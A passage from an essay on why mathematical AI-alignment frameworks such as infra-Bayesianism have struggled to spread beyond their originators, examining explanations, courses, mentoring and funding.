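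Gilboa and Schmeidler favoured one particular *h*, the best possible prize. This works for the urn when yellow wins, but when yellow loses it makes the agent switch from red to black, so the problem recurs. In Hanany and Klibanoff's *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (2007), the agent applies Bayes' rule to only some of its distributions, selected according to the choice it faces and the plan it made. They described their rules as the first to respect an agent's plans in general while still allowing the usual choices about Ellsberg's urn.

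Specialists needed years to find good rules even for a problem with three colours of ball, so part of the difficulty comes from the subject and not from Kosoy and Appel's writing.

### What the 2020 posts asked of a reader

The original posts go beyond the urn to agents that act over time. Such an agent needs a policy, a rule for what to do after every possible history. Diffractor and Vanessa found that two different sets of environments can be indistinguishable under every policy. They therefore replace the set of environments, as their basic object, with a function that gives a set of pairs like (*m*, *c*) for each policy. They also allow some weights in *m* to be negative in intermediate steps. They then rebuild much of probability theory for these objects and add the prefix "infra" to the results, as in "infradistributions" and "infrakernels".

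Diffractor and Vanessa also needed a way to handle predictors. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or with an open box that holds $1,000. The closed box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. Diffractor and Vanessa call the worst case Murphy and let Murphy choose between environments, one for each prediction. They add a rule that an agent who proves the prediction wrong goes to "Nirvana" and gets infinite reward. Murphy chooses the environment that gives the agent the least reward, so it never picks one where the prediction would be wrong.

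With a perfect predictor, taking one box is then worth at least $1,000,000 and taking both is worth at least $1,000, so the agent takes one. The trick works, but a newcomer might stop there and wonder what kind of theory this is. One author wrote in a later review that the trick had first seemed a "weird hack" but followed naturally once they had made the mathematics elegant.

The first three posts appeared in August 2020. LessWrong estimates their reading time at 82 minutes, plus 153 minutes for five posts of proofs, but most people would need longer because functional analysis is slower to read than a typical blog post. Diffractor and Vanessa warned that nobody could read the sequence in one sitting. They organised a group reading on a chat server and hoped to find collaborators there, since they saw plenty of "shovel-ready work". Votes suggest that many readers did not continue past the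 introduction, which has 111 points, compared with 41 for the second post and 22 for the third. The decline is steep, although votes are a crude measure and introductions usually attract more of them.

### "Bounced off"

Nineteen months later, in March 2022, Abram Demski, in *[Closed] Job Offering*, advertised for someone to help explain the theory. Demski badly wanted it to succeed but reported that it had a communication problem. Several people Demski had talked to "bounced off" the existing posts, and Demski suspected that nearly everyone did. Demski had worked carefully through the first three posts and reread the notes more than once, but still could not apply the ideas with confidence. Demski works on closely related problems, so lack of ability or background can't explain the difficulty.

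The applicant had to be able to understand all of the mathematics, mainly topology, functional analysis, measure theory and convex analysis. The tasks would probably include creating new explanations from the ground up and helping with a textbook and exercises.

The comments mostly support Demski. One reader had looked through four of the posts and still couldn't say in words what an inframeasure was. Another asked for a self-contained article of five to fifteen pages, noting that people could at least get the main idea of logical induction from a short version or a talk. A third, who had a background in mathematics, had also given up, and added that it was hard to tell whether the theory was worth the time to learn without already knowing what it was about. We can't tell from the comments what share of readers gave up, since people who answer an advertisement about bad explanations are likely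 to have had trouble with them, but some of those who gave up were the sort of people who might have contributed.

People admired the theory despite its difficulty. One reader of the introduction called the sequence a favourite among the agent foundations work of 2020 "without actually understanding it".

### Six years of rewriting

Explanations of the theory had appeared before the advertisement. adamShimi's *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* came out in January 2021. In March 2021, Filan interviewed Kosoy for a podcast, partly to make the theory easier to understand. One of Demski's commenters thought the interview was the first thing on the subject they had not given up on. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan 2022) went over the basics again before turning to Kosoy's newer work on how an agent could think of itself as one part of a physical universe.

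Most of the other rewrites came in 2022 and 2023. Two introductions appeared in May 2022, and exercises and a series of videos for beginners followed that September. A reader later asked whether Demski's search had led to a hire who produced something, and the answer was yes. In 2023 Wentworth offered $500 for an explanation in the language of game theory. An introduction without technical language and a "redistillation" of about 12,000 words also appeared that year. Kosoy posted video lectures on the wider research agenda in 2024.

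The originators kept changing the theory while other people explained it. In the later review, one of them said they could now explain many of the posts better from scratch, and was writing a "living textbook" to keep up with new results. A reader could rebuild much of the theory from a set of exercises, but these needed testing, and few people had worked through all of them. The same originator worried about releasing the exercises in the wrong form and kept sending people private links, so for a time the best material was hard to find.

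The vocabulary also changed. Appel and Kosoy called a credal set a "crisp infradistribution" in the early posts and an "imprecise belief" in their 2025 paper. Someone who learned the notation in 2020 had to relearn some of it. The introduction to the original sequence now opens with a note advising newcomers not to start there, because the sequence uses obsolete notation and was not written to teach.

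The note refers them instead to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, published in five parts between May and December 2025. Gelb begins with what is wrong with ordinary Bayesian agents, then teaches standard reinforcement learning before introducing anything new. Parts three and four use only credal sets, which are enough to define learning and regret. The fifth part introduces the more general objects needed for Newcomb's problem and similar puzzles. LessWrong estimates that the five parts take 79 minutes to read, about the same as the first three posts of 2020, but that the proofs take 24 minutes instead of 153.

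Meanwhile, Kosoy and Appel had begun to write for learning theorists. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), a master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, studies an agent that repeatedly picks one of several options, each with its own credal set of outcomes. The thesis uses the established terms of imprecise probability, an existing branch of mathematics that deals with sets of distributions.

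Appel and Kosoy's 2025 paper extends a known method for measuring how hard a decision problem is to learn. They announced it on LessWrong as "infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory", but the paper's title uses the learning theorists' word "robust" instead. They also improved on others' published results for related problems. In one of these, an agent plays *T* episodes of *H* steps each, in a world with *S* states and *A* actions. The earlier bound on regret grew as *T*^(2/3), while theirs grows as √*T*, though their algorithm is too slow to be practical. A learning theorist can compare the two bounds without knowing what an infradistribution is.

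*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) uses similarly standard language. The learner may give several answers at once, and Kosoy shows that, up to logarithmic factors, the lowest achievable number of mistakes in *N* rounds either stays constant or grows like √*N* or *N*.

### Did more people join?

If the argument from difficulty is right, outsiders should have done more research after each wave of explanation. Kosoy or Appel wrote every signed post from before 2022 on LessWrong's list that applies or extends the theory. Other people wrote a few later. In December 2022, Pablo Villalobos compared infradistributions with a theory of causal abstraction. Yegreg posted on quantum logic in 2023, and in 2024 used Kosoy's theory of physical agents to interpret quantum mechanics. Also in 2024, hannagabor wrote about "infra-Bayesian haggling".

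The most interesting exchange was about the theory's content. In 2023 David Matolcsi wrote a long, mostly critical review, then argued that the theory leads naturally to a "monotonicity principle", which Matolcsi considered a problem. Two years later Marcus Ogren published a non-monotonic version of infra-Bayesian physicalism. One person's objection and another's revised theory are the kind of evidence needed for the test about definitions.

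The increase is real but small, and most of these writers appear on the list only once or within a single year. It is also hard to attribute the increase to the explanations alone. In 2022 there was an opening for a mathematician to work on Kosoy's agenda, and ALTER, an organisation she is associated with, offered a prize and a fast track into alignment research. Yegreg's first post came out of a research sprint at a training programme. Some newcomers may have come for a job, a prize or a mentor, and anyone Kosoy employed or supervised would not count as uptake. The list doesn't show why people came or whether Kosoy employed or supervised them, and it leaves out the names of people who wrote a post together.

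The clearest case of uptake came in May 2026, five months after Gelb's last instalment. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, for simple problems with finitely many outcomes. Neither Kosoy nor Appel is among the fifteen authors. Kairos and the mentoring programme SPAR funded the work, and Paul Rapoport was the mentor.

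One of their experiments has two levers. In "risky" worlds, the lever that usually gives the higher reward can also make the agent lose 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, an ordinary Bayesian agent that initially assumed only 1% were risky had catastrophes in 65% of runs. The infra-Bayesian agent, which did not assign a probability to the risk, had them in 4% of runs. A Bayesian agent with the right starting assumption did equally well. When nearly all worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent that had the right odds.

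The paper passes the test about outsiders' results, and because Rapoport led the group, it is at least one sign that someone other than the founders can train newcomers. It is weaker evidence that a good rewrite helps. The paper cites Gelb to explain what is wrong with Bayesian learning, but it cites the 2020 posts for the machinery inside its agent, including the pairs (*m*, *c*) and the update rule. Gelb may well have drawn in some of its authors, but they still needed the old posts and were evidently able to get through them.

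The papers in standard language have not yet brought in new authors, though it is early to expect much. Kosoy and Appel wrote one together. Kosoy wrote the thesis and *Ambiguous Online Learning* alone, and in 2026 turned to a series on predicting sequences of symbols, also as sole author. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) gives fast algorithms that make few mistakes on highly repetitive sequences. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, 2026) gives faster algorithms that cover a narrower range of sequences.

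The new papers belong to ordinary learning theory, but they still use private vocabulary, such as "zipline programs", which build a word by interleaving shorter ones. In *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026), Kosoy takes a setting that Joshi and colleagues call "online mistake-unaware learning for contextual bandits" and renames it "multivalued online learning", which is arguably a better name. New terms are common in mathematics, and readers tolerate them when they want the theorem.

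### Hard mathematics that spread

The main reply to the argument from difficulty is that plenty of mathematics spreads despite being hard to learn and full of strange words. For example, active inference, a theory of how organisms perceive and act, is notoriously difficult but has a large following.

The economists' work on sets of probabilities is a closer comparison because it shares much of infra-Bayesianism's mathematical core. EconPapers, an economics index, counts 255 citations of Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 paper. Other researchers also changed or tested its rules for updating without needing permission or a private link, which is better evidence of uptake. Pires set out axioms for a rival rule that updates every distribution in the set. Hanany and Klibanoff required updates to respect the agent's plan and worked out which rules would do so. Dominiak and colleagues tested the competing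 rules in a laboratory.

Work outside infra-Bayesianism has also brought credal sets into learning theory. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) uses them to bound a model's errors on data from a different distribution than its training data. Cuzzolin's *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty* (2024) addresses realisability, the assumption that infra-Bayesianism was meant to weaken. So some researchers can handle this sort of mathematics and care about related questions. Pure mathematicians have shown less interest. The *infra-Bayesianism* entry in nLab, an online reference work for mathematicians, is a few sentences long and dates from May 2023.

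The comparison isn't entirely fair to Kosoy and Appel. Readers have had 33 years to find the 1993 paper and only six to find infra-Bayesianism. Economics is also a much larger field than AI alignment, with journals that publish this kind of result and departments that hire people for it. These differences count against the third premise, because they are reasons other than difficulty why one body of hard mathematics might spread and another stay with its founders.

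Private notation still matters, but in a narrower way than the argument supposes. An economist who learns the standard language of multiple priors can read hundreds of papers by different people. Learning the 2020 notation may have taken similar effort, but it only let a reader follow Diffractor and Vanessa, and the reader then had to relearn parts of it. The mathematician who answered Demski's advertisement worried about getting so little for the effort. Gelb's rewrite makes the theory easier to learn, but a reader still needs some reason to think that the effort will lead to a result, a job or at least a conversation with someone else who has learned it.

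## Textbooks, courses and mentors

A framework spreads when people can learn it without its originator, as students have long learned calculus without Newton. Another explanation for founder dependence is that these frameworks had no textbooks or courses, so learning one took up the originator's time. Even a reader who gets through the mathematics will have questions, and for some of these frameworks hardly anyone but the originator could answer them. An originator who is also trying to prove theorems has little time to teach.

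A newcomer needs definitions, proofs and exercises, which a good textbook can teach in the founder's place. A newcomer also needs tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to put it fully into words. In mathematics this includes a sense of which problems are within reach and when to give up on a proof. Researchers mostly pick it up by working with someone who already has it, and at first only the founder does.

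### What existed before 2026

BlueDot, a non-profit that teaches AI safety online, already offered some reading on agent foundations. Its *Unit 7* covers embedded agency, logical induction, infra-Bayesianism and finite factored sets in 2 hours and 50 minutes, or about 40 minutes each. For a 2023 version of the course, BlueDot listed 100 minutes of reading on its *Resources* page, made infra-Bayesianism optional and warned that the week could not cover the field in depth. A student can learn what a framework is for in 40 minutes, but not how to prove new theorems in it.

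Most people who wanted more had to work through forum posts. Infra-Bayesianism probably had the most teaching material of the eight frameworks, since Kosoy prepared a good deal for her learning-theoretic agenda and other people rewrote the theory.

For some time Kosoy sent a reading list privately to anyone who asked. She hesitated to publish it because she had not read every book on it in full, but eventually decided that a flawed list was better than none. It includes more than a dozen textbooks, on subjects such as computational complexity, functional analysis, probability and reinforcement learning, and often says which chapters matter most. Nearly all of this is standard material taught at good universities, so students hardly need Kosoy to prepare them. But someone who spent a month on each book would need more than a year.

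*Video lectures on the learning-theoretic agenda* (Kosoy, 2024) goes further into the research. Its 24 recordings start with AIXI and go on to infra-Bayesianism, Newcomb's problem and many other topics. They don't cover infra-Bayesian physicalism. Kosoy apologised for the bad sound.

In 2025 Gergely Szucs and Alex Flint organised a course with homework and lecture notes for people who wanted to join the agenda but lacked the background. Kosoy published the recordings as *Lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment* (Kosoy, 2025). Szucs, a later contributor to the theory who had written about infra-Bayesianism and quantum mechanics as "Yegreg" in the previous two years, was now helping to train others. But the course taught standard learning theory and referred students to Gelb's posts for infra-Bayesianism. The organisers had no plans to run it again.

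### Learning research from Kosoy

Students who finished the lectures still had to learn how to do research on the agenda, so Kosoy invited them to apply to work with her.

She had been mentoring since the winter 2022 cohort of MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers. By late 2023 her first group had published at least three pieces of work, and the work that impressed her most was still unpublished. One of the group had taken a long-term position working on the agenda. In the growth model above, a founder who teaches alone and keeps one recruit a year has ten recruits after ten years. One cohort is far too small a sample to estimate a rate, but it suggests that this route can be slow even when it works.

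Relying on teachers in one country also makes the training fragile. Kosoy had planned to bring researchers to Israel for a short internship, but she postponed it indefinitely because of the war. If the agenda had had teachers in several countries, people could have trained elsewhere.

In 2026 she took applications through PIBBSS, another organisation that runs research fellowships. Her typical applicant was a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher in mathematics or computer science, and she required experience of proving original theorems. Each fellow would choose a project from her list, which usually meant writing a more detailed or rigorous account of an idea already in the agenda, perhaps with some basic results. Exceptional fellows might then get a paid position at CORAL, her research organisation, if it had the money.

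This seems like a sensible apprenticeship, because a newcomer gets a manageable task and the field gets a better explanation. But an account of Kosoy's idea written under her supervision is not uptake, and it is relevant to founder dependence only if the person who wrote it later works on the theory without her.

Some of the outsiders' posts on infra-Bayesianism may therefore be weaker evidence than they look about whether a stranger could change the theory's definitions, though this doesn't make their mathematics any worse. The 2024 post on "infra-Bayesian haggling" shares its subject with two of the lectures Kosoy gave to her MATS scholars, and its author may have been one of those scholars. Marcus Ogren, who published the non-monotonic version of infra-Bayesian physicalism, is Kosoy's spouse and edited the lecture videos.

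Infra-Bayesianism had a reading list, lectures, exercises and several introductions, but still gained few independent researchers. A lack of teaching materials does not easily explain this. If the cause was a shortage of teaching, it must have been mainly a shortage of mentoring.

### How scarce mentors are

AI safety as a whole does not seem to lack willing mentors. In 2025, mentor applications at MATS were growing by a factor of 2.2 a year and fellow applications by a factor of 1.8, while the number of researchers put to work was growing by a factor of only 1.25. If those rates lasted three years, mentor applications would grow more than tenfold and fellow applications nearly sixfold, but the number of working researchers would only roughly double. The main constraint would then be the number of programmes and of people able to start and run them.

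These figures are weak evidence of how many mentors any one theory has. Most AI safety research is experimental, and someone who can supervise a project on language models usually can't supervise one on infra-Bayesianism. More mentors elsewhere may even make it harder for a small framework to attract talented newcomers, because they have more alternatives. Anthropic, for example, has had more than 200 fellows in its safety research programme since early 2025.

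When mentors are scarce, newcomers can teach each other. The AFFINE seminar near Prague tried this with thirty participants in 2026. *AFFINE a retrospective* (2026) argues that the usual pairing of mentor and student does not scale, because there are few really good mentors, and that it discourages the independence the organisers wanted. The organisers built an app where participants could list topics they were willing to explain, and they report that most of the learning took place between participants.

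In the growth model, this means letting recruits teach almost immediately. But people in a group can only teach each other what at least one of them already knows. AFFINE credits nineteen mentors, including Kosoy and Demski, though some were there only temporarily. We therefore can't tell from AFFINE how well its thirty newcomers would have done with only one mentor.

Participants rated how strongly they would recommend the seminar at an average of 9.1 out of 10. A month later they were in touch with about seven others from the group, which could matter a lot in a field where people often work alone. AFFINE's organisers wanted participants to think about how to frame the alignment problem, not to produce research, so they told them not to work on anything they could make significant progress on in a month.

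AFFINE's organisers expect this skill to become scarcer relative to technical ability as AI improves. Demski told them that Claude 4.8 had passed a tipping point and made it possible to keep making progress, and the organisers had seen further gains in mathematics with its successor, Fable. If AI systems can check a newcomer's proofs and explain difficult definitions, the founder has less routine teaching to do. A newcomer would still need to learn which definitions are worth having, and the organisers doubt that they can rely on current systems for that.

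### A month-long course for mathematicians

The largest change came from Iliad, which by 2026 was running courses and fellowships as well as conferences. Iliad's *Announcement* in February introduced a course called the Iliad Intensive and a three-month research fellowship. Both grew out of a pilot residency with PIBBSS.

The first course took place in London in April. Iliad admitted 16 of 40 applicants and gave each $5,000 towards travel and housing. The course had twenty one-day modules, each with about six and a half hours of learning. Students heard lectures, read papers, solved problems and wrote code. Iliad looked mainly for people with degrees in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, but the bar was not very high at first. It told one person that their undergraduate calculus and probability, along with the linear algebra and real analysis they had taught themselves,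 would probably have been enough for April.

In May, Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel (2026) released the lecture notes and exercises as *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials*, partly so that people could study on their own. About twenty people contributed, more than the seventeen who set out the eight frameworks. The mathematical exercises come with solutions, so a student working alone can check an answer without writing to a framework's founder. Some modules also include notes on how the April teachers taught them, which should help people who want to teach the subject but did not invent it.

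The eight frameworks received very different amounts of time:

| Framework | Place in the April 2026 course |
|---|---|
| Natural latents | One day, shared with condensation |
| Condensation | One day, shared with natural latents |
| Logical induction | Part of a day on agent foundations |
| Heuristic arguments | Part of a day on worst-case interpretability |
| Infra-Bayesianism | No module |
| Cartesian frames | No module |
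| Finite factored sets | No module |
| Shard theory | No module |

Iliad's day on agent foundations covered logical induction, tiling agents, Löb's theorem, decision theory, arguments for coherent preferences and the thermodynamics of optimisation, which leaves roughly an hour for each. AIXI had about half a day elsewhere. Singular learning theory and computational mechanics, which both come from outside alignment, had a full day each. The first is Sumio Watanabe's account of learning in models where many parameter settings give the same function. The second studies what a system must keep track of to predict a random process as well as possible.

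Infra-Bayesianism's absence from the timetable is striking, given how much material on it already existed. The organisers knew about it, since Iliad listed Kosoy as a confirmed speaker for its first conference in 2024. A single day may be too short for a theory with so many prerequisites, or the organisers may have thought other subjects more useful. They also had more material than would fit in a month and planned to change the modules over time, so one timetable shouldn't be taken as their judgement of the theory.

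Participants mostly liked the course and recommended it to others. But Iliad acknowledged that the teaching was not always as good as it wanted, and that not everyone agreed with the choice of topics. This is unsurprising for a first attempt with so many contributors.

Publishing the materials also exposed them to correction. They include a standard argument about an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Such an agent could accept a series of trades, liking each one, and end up worse off. The stated conclusion is that any agent that reliably avoids losses like this must act as if it had a utility function. A commenter who had written a well-known objection to this conclusion was surprised that the materials didn't mention the controversy, and another commenter agreed that the objection was true and important. Few people get the chance to object like this when a founder teaches in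 private. The comments also mention that the Dovetail fellowship, a separate programme, had put the materials on its reading list.

### Growth during 2026

Iliad originally planned to run the course every second month. After the April and June courses, it scheduled a three-week version in Berkeley in August, then one course a month from September to November, alternating between London and Berkeley. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, a listing of jobs and courses, lists a later cohort at about 35 people. If all five courses after April had been that large, about 190 people would have taken the Intensive in its first year. This estimate is based on planned sizes, and the real number may well be lower.

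The fellowship is meant to give people research experience, which a month of lessons can't. Fellows work with a mentor for about three months. Those in the autumn cohort received $6,000 a month for travel and housing. Iliad (2026) then added three more cohorts, starting in October, November and December. It said that it had enough good applicants and that people should enter the field as soon as possible because little time was left before very powerful AI.

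The course can reduce the time mentors spend on basics, but the fellowship needs more mentors with each new cohort. If these are mostly the originators, Iliad will have given them better-prepared students but will still depend on their time. Judging by the topics, many mentors probably won't be originators. Effective Altruism's listing for the autumn fellowship includes simplicity, causality, abstractions, computational mechanics and the geometry of neural networks, and most of these have more experts than a single framework does. The earlier residency with PIBBSS offered a similar range, and heuristic arguments were among its better-developed projects.

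Iliad's conferences also grew in planned size. Iliad expected more than 100 people at the first, in 2024, and again in 2025, and planned for 150 to 200 in August 2026. These figures are targets from announcements, not attendance counts. At the 2026 conference, Iliad let participants propose and lead their own sessions, so a recent student could present work to people who had not supervised it.

### What would count as success

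The April students finished only about seven months ago, and the autumn fellows finished on December 4. Attendance and good reviews show that people want to learn this material, but it is too early to tell whether any framework now depends less on its founder.

The clearest success would be for former students to publish results in a framework without its originator as co-author, employer or supervisor, and better still, for some of them to teach it to others. Counting all publications would overstate this kind of success. Anthropic reports that over 65% of its fellows have published work from their fellowship, which is a good result for a training programme. But if every graduate of a similar programme wrote one paper with Wentworth and then left, natural latents would have more papers and still depend on him just as much.

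The best example of this kind of success so far is the infra-Bayesian agent that Aryal and colleagues built with Rapoport as mentor. Iliad played no part in it. The project shows that a framework can gain a second teacher before it has a standard course.

The uneven timetable allows a rough test of the argument. If courses matter, work by outsiders should increase more over the next few years for natural latents, condensation and logical induction than for infra-Bayesianism, Cartesian frames and finite factored sets. A difference in that direction would not settle the question, because Iliad presumably chose subjects that already looked promising or had people available to teach them. Iliad could learn more by comparing applicants near its admission cutoff. Some of the 24 people it turned away in April must have been nearly as strong as the weakest of the 16 it admitted. If those just above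 the cutoff later did much more research in these frameworks than those just below it, the course would explain part of the difference. With so few people, Iliad would need to combine several cohorts.

Courses can also be a result of uptake. People write textbooks when there are students to read them, and lecturers tend to teach what their colleagues already use. In autumn 2026 the computer scientist Aaron Roth taught a graduate course on the mathematics of alignment at the University of Pennsylvania. The topic outline he published in *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment* covers voting theory, learning from human preferences, prediction and debate between AI systems, and includes none of the eight frameworks. Many of its topics come from economics and computer science, where large communities had studied them for years, so they did not need the course in order to spread.

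Former students will also need time. The residency that preceded Iliad's fellowship aimed to help its members get 6 to 24 months of further funding, and Effective Altruism's listing gives the same range for the fellowship. A mathematician who has just learned a framework could easily need that long to prove a first substantial result in it.

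## Funding that goes to individuals

When a mathematician finishes one of these courses or fellowships and wants to continue, someone has to pay them. Another explanation for founder dependence is that hardly anyone does. The argument has three premises:

1. Funders paid theorists through personal grants.
2. A personal grant buys the originator's time but creates no posts for other people.
3. Without posts, newcomers who have learned a framework leave.

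In the growth model, jobs raise *s*, the share of newcomers who stay. They cost much more than courses because each one requires a salary every year. If each researcher costs $200,000 a year, roughly what Kosoy's group spends per person, the 7.5 recruits of a founder who has taught alone for ten years would cost $1.5 million a year.

### Grants to named people

Some theorists lived on personal grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) lists a $100,000 grant to Kosoy for independent research, about a fifth of that round's total. Its *May 2021* (2021) lists a $35,000 grant to Wentworth, also for independent research.

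More recently, much of the money has come from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes these grants:

| Recipient | Amount recommended |
|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 |
| David Lorell | $230,000 |
| James Payor | $202,000 |
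| CORAL (Kosoy and Appel) | $140,000 |

All of them except Payor originated one of the eight frameworks. The five grants come to about $1.4 million, or 4% of the $34.3 million recommended in the round. Wentworth and Lorell write papers together but have separate grants, each for "research led by" the person named. Only the grant for Eisenstat's programme looks large enough to pay more than one person.

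Other founders had salaried jobs. Garrabrant worked at MIRI while developing logical induction, Cartesian frames and finite factored sets. Heuristic arguments came from the Alignment Research Center. So at least half of the eight frameworks came from organisations with staff, and it isn't obvious that they depend less on their founders than infra-Bayesianism or natural latents do. A founder's salary may be more secure than a grant, but like a grant to an individual, it doesn't pay for a second researcher.

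### CORAL's accounts

Kosoy's organisation, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), shows how much this kind of funding can support. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* is Kosoy's application for money to hire a third researcher, made through Manifund, a website where people post projects and donors choose which to support. The application is undated but was online by March 2026. If the Survival and Flourishing Fund money it mentions is the 2025 grant, Kosoy wrote it in 2025 or early 2026.

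The team consisted of Kosoy and Appel, and had spent about $400,000 in the past year. The money came from five sources:

- the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research;
- a donor lottery run by the charity Effective Ventures, in which donors pool their money and a randomly chosen winner decides where it goes;
- the Long-Term Future Fund;
- MIRI;
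- the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund paid Kosoy directly rather than through CORAL. The $140,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025 would have covered about four months of spending at this rate. Such a budget makes it hard to offer anyone a long-term job, especially when part of it depends on who wins a lottery.

Kosoy wanted funding to cover the new researcher's salary, overheads and conference travel for about a year. The application raised $0 and received no comments. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody explained why they hadn't given, and some large funders may never have looked at the application. Kosoy also acknowledged that CORAL might not find a suitable person, or might hire someone who wasn't skilled enough.

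CORAL's accounts support the claim that these grants created few jobs. But a third researcher there would have worked for Kosoy, so their papers would not have counted as uptake. A bigger laboratory could have trained people who later worked on the theory elsewhere, but they would have needed jobs outside CORAL to do so.

Personal grants can also go to people other than a theory's originator. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, gave Lukas Holter Melgaard £9,600 for a three-month project summarising infra-Bayesianism. Grants like this can pay newcomers, though three months is only about long enough to learn and explain the theory.

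### The mentorship programme that did not happen

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy wrote that progress per hour of work had been good and that she would put considerable effort into recruiting more researchers. She had already mentored through MATS when she announced her own programme on 16 February 2025. In *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* (2025), she expected to accept two to four people, who would receive a stipend from the end of May to the end of August.

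Applicants had to meet about the same mathematical standard as her later PIBBSS fellows and be at least considering alignment as a long-term career. She did not ask for formal credentials but preferred people who had written at least one academic paper or something comparable. In April she would send them a test of several math problems.

Participants would work mostly online, joining a weekly video call with Kosoy and attending a two-week workshop in Israel or Europe. Each would work alone or in a group on an expository project of the kind she later offered PIBBSS fellows. When a reader asked to see the list of projects before deciding whether to apply, she added nine examples. They included "metacognitive agents", "string machines" and the question of when an agent that judges its options with credal sets can learn to do well. The best participants would be strong candidates for further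 grants or positions that she was still "seeking to create".

She then cancelled that year's programme for lack of funding and suggested that people who wanted her as a mentor apply to PIBBSS.

The stipends need not have cost much. At $6,000 a month, the rate Iliad later paid its autumn fellows, supporting two to four people for three months would have cost $36,000 to $72,000, plus the cost of the workshop. The larger figure is about 0.2% of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in grants in 2025. So a lack of money in AI safety as a whole was probably not the obstacle, though even a small sum can be hard to raise in a few months.

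Money may not have been the only problem. Before the cancellation, Kosoy commented that interest had been "modest" and asked people who had decided against applying what would change their minds. One reader had put off deciding until after a course in learning theory. Kosoy wanted only two to four people, so modest interest might have been enough, but it is a reason to doubt that many trained mathematicians were waiting for her to find the money.

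### Do newcomers leave for lack of a post?

There is less evidence for this than for the rest of the argument. By the time of the Manifund application, CORAL's team was only Kosoy and Appel. The MATS scholar who had taken a long-term position on the agenda had therefore either stopped working on it or found another employer, but we don't know which.

Another would-be contributor applied through Manifund for living expenses to build full-time on Kosoy's recent work. The applicant wanted to find a better measure of a hypothesis's simplicity than Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. The application received no bids. The applicant had studied relevant subjects and programmed for many years but listed no published theorems, so donors may have doubted the applicant's experience rather than the theory.

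Most outsiders who wrote about infra-Bayesianism did so once or within a single year. They may have stopped because there were no jobs, or because they tried the theory and preferred something else. Telling these explanations apart would require asking people why they stopped, or comparing those who received long grants with similar people who did not.

Kairos and SPAR, which run training programmes for AI safety in general, supported the best example of uptake so far, the infra-Bayesian agent by Aryal and colleagues. That work needed neither a grant to Kosoy nor a post at CORAL. Kairos has since announced $50 million over two years from Coefficient Giving, the large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy.

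That is about $25 million a year. By comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy gave around $12 million to technical work on alignment and oversight in the year before July 2025. Even a small share of the new money could matter more than all the personal grants above if it reaches people who want to work on theories of agents. But general programmes fund many kinds of research, and their participants may well choose research with better job prospects.

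### What Open Philanthropy thought of MIRI

The argument also implies that money for an institution should have helped. MIRI received a good deal of such money, though at first much less than it could have used.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research in unusual detail. MIRI chose five recent results for the review. Four were about how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims, and one of the five was an unfinished paper by Kosoy. Four technical advisers, including Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, reviewed the four written papers. Outside computer scientists also reviewed them, though Open Philanthropy could find only one with the right background for the most specialised paper. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

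Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, except for the specialised paper. Kosoy's paper got very mixed reviews. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. They also strongly agreed that such work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. In 2026 this looks like their most important objection, since AI based on deep learning already does much of what they had in mind.

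Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for the year. Its doubts about agent foundations were the main reason it decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire another four to six full-time researchers. It still made a grant because it was unsure of its own judgement and wanted more people with different approaches working on AI risk. MIRI (2016) called the grant its largest to date and hoped that, with other donations, it would let the research team double again.

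The review was not a fair test of all of MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, and MIRI had warned that, whether or not it had made progress, reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without more discussion than they had time for. No outside reviewer saw the fifth result, logical induction, because MIRI had not yet written it up.

Open Philanthropy (2017) gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because a highly regarded machine learning researcher had reviewed MIRI's work on logical induction very favourably. Open Philanthropy's advisers were still sceptical on balance, but it now saw a much stronger case that MIRI's research might be extremely valuable.

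Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records two more grants to MIRI, $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. MIRI planned to spend part of the 2019 grant on summer fellows, workshops and internships, the kind of training the frameworks needed.

The four grants come to $14.6 million, so an institution that worked on agent foundations had money to fund positions. But the grants were for MIRI as a whole, which from 2017 put most of its effort into other research, so they didn't build a community around the theories. The $1.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy declined to give MIRI in 2016 might have done more for the theories than the larger grants that followed, because at the time MIRI planned to spend about half its research time on them.

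### Public money goes mostly to groups

Governments have recently begun to pay for mathematical work on safe AI, usually at universities. Britain has two relevant programmes.

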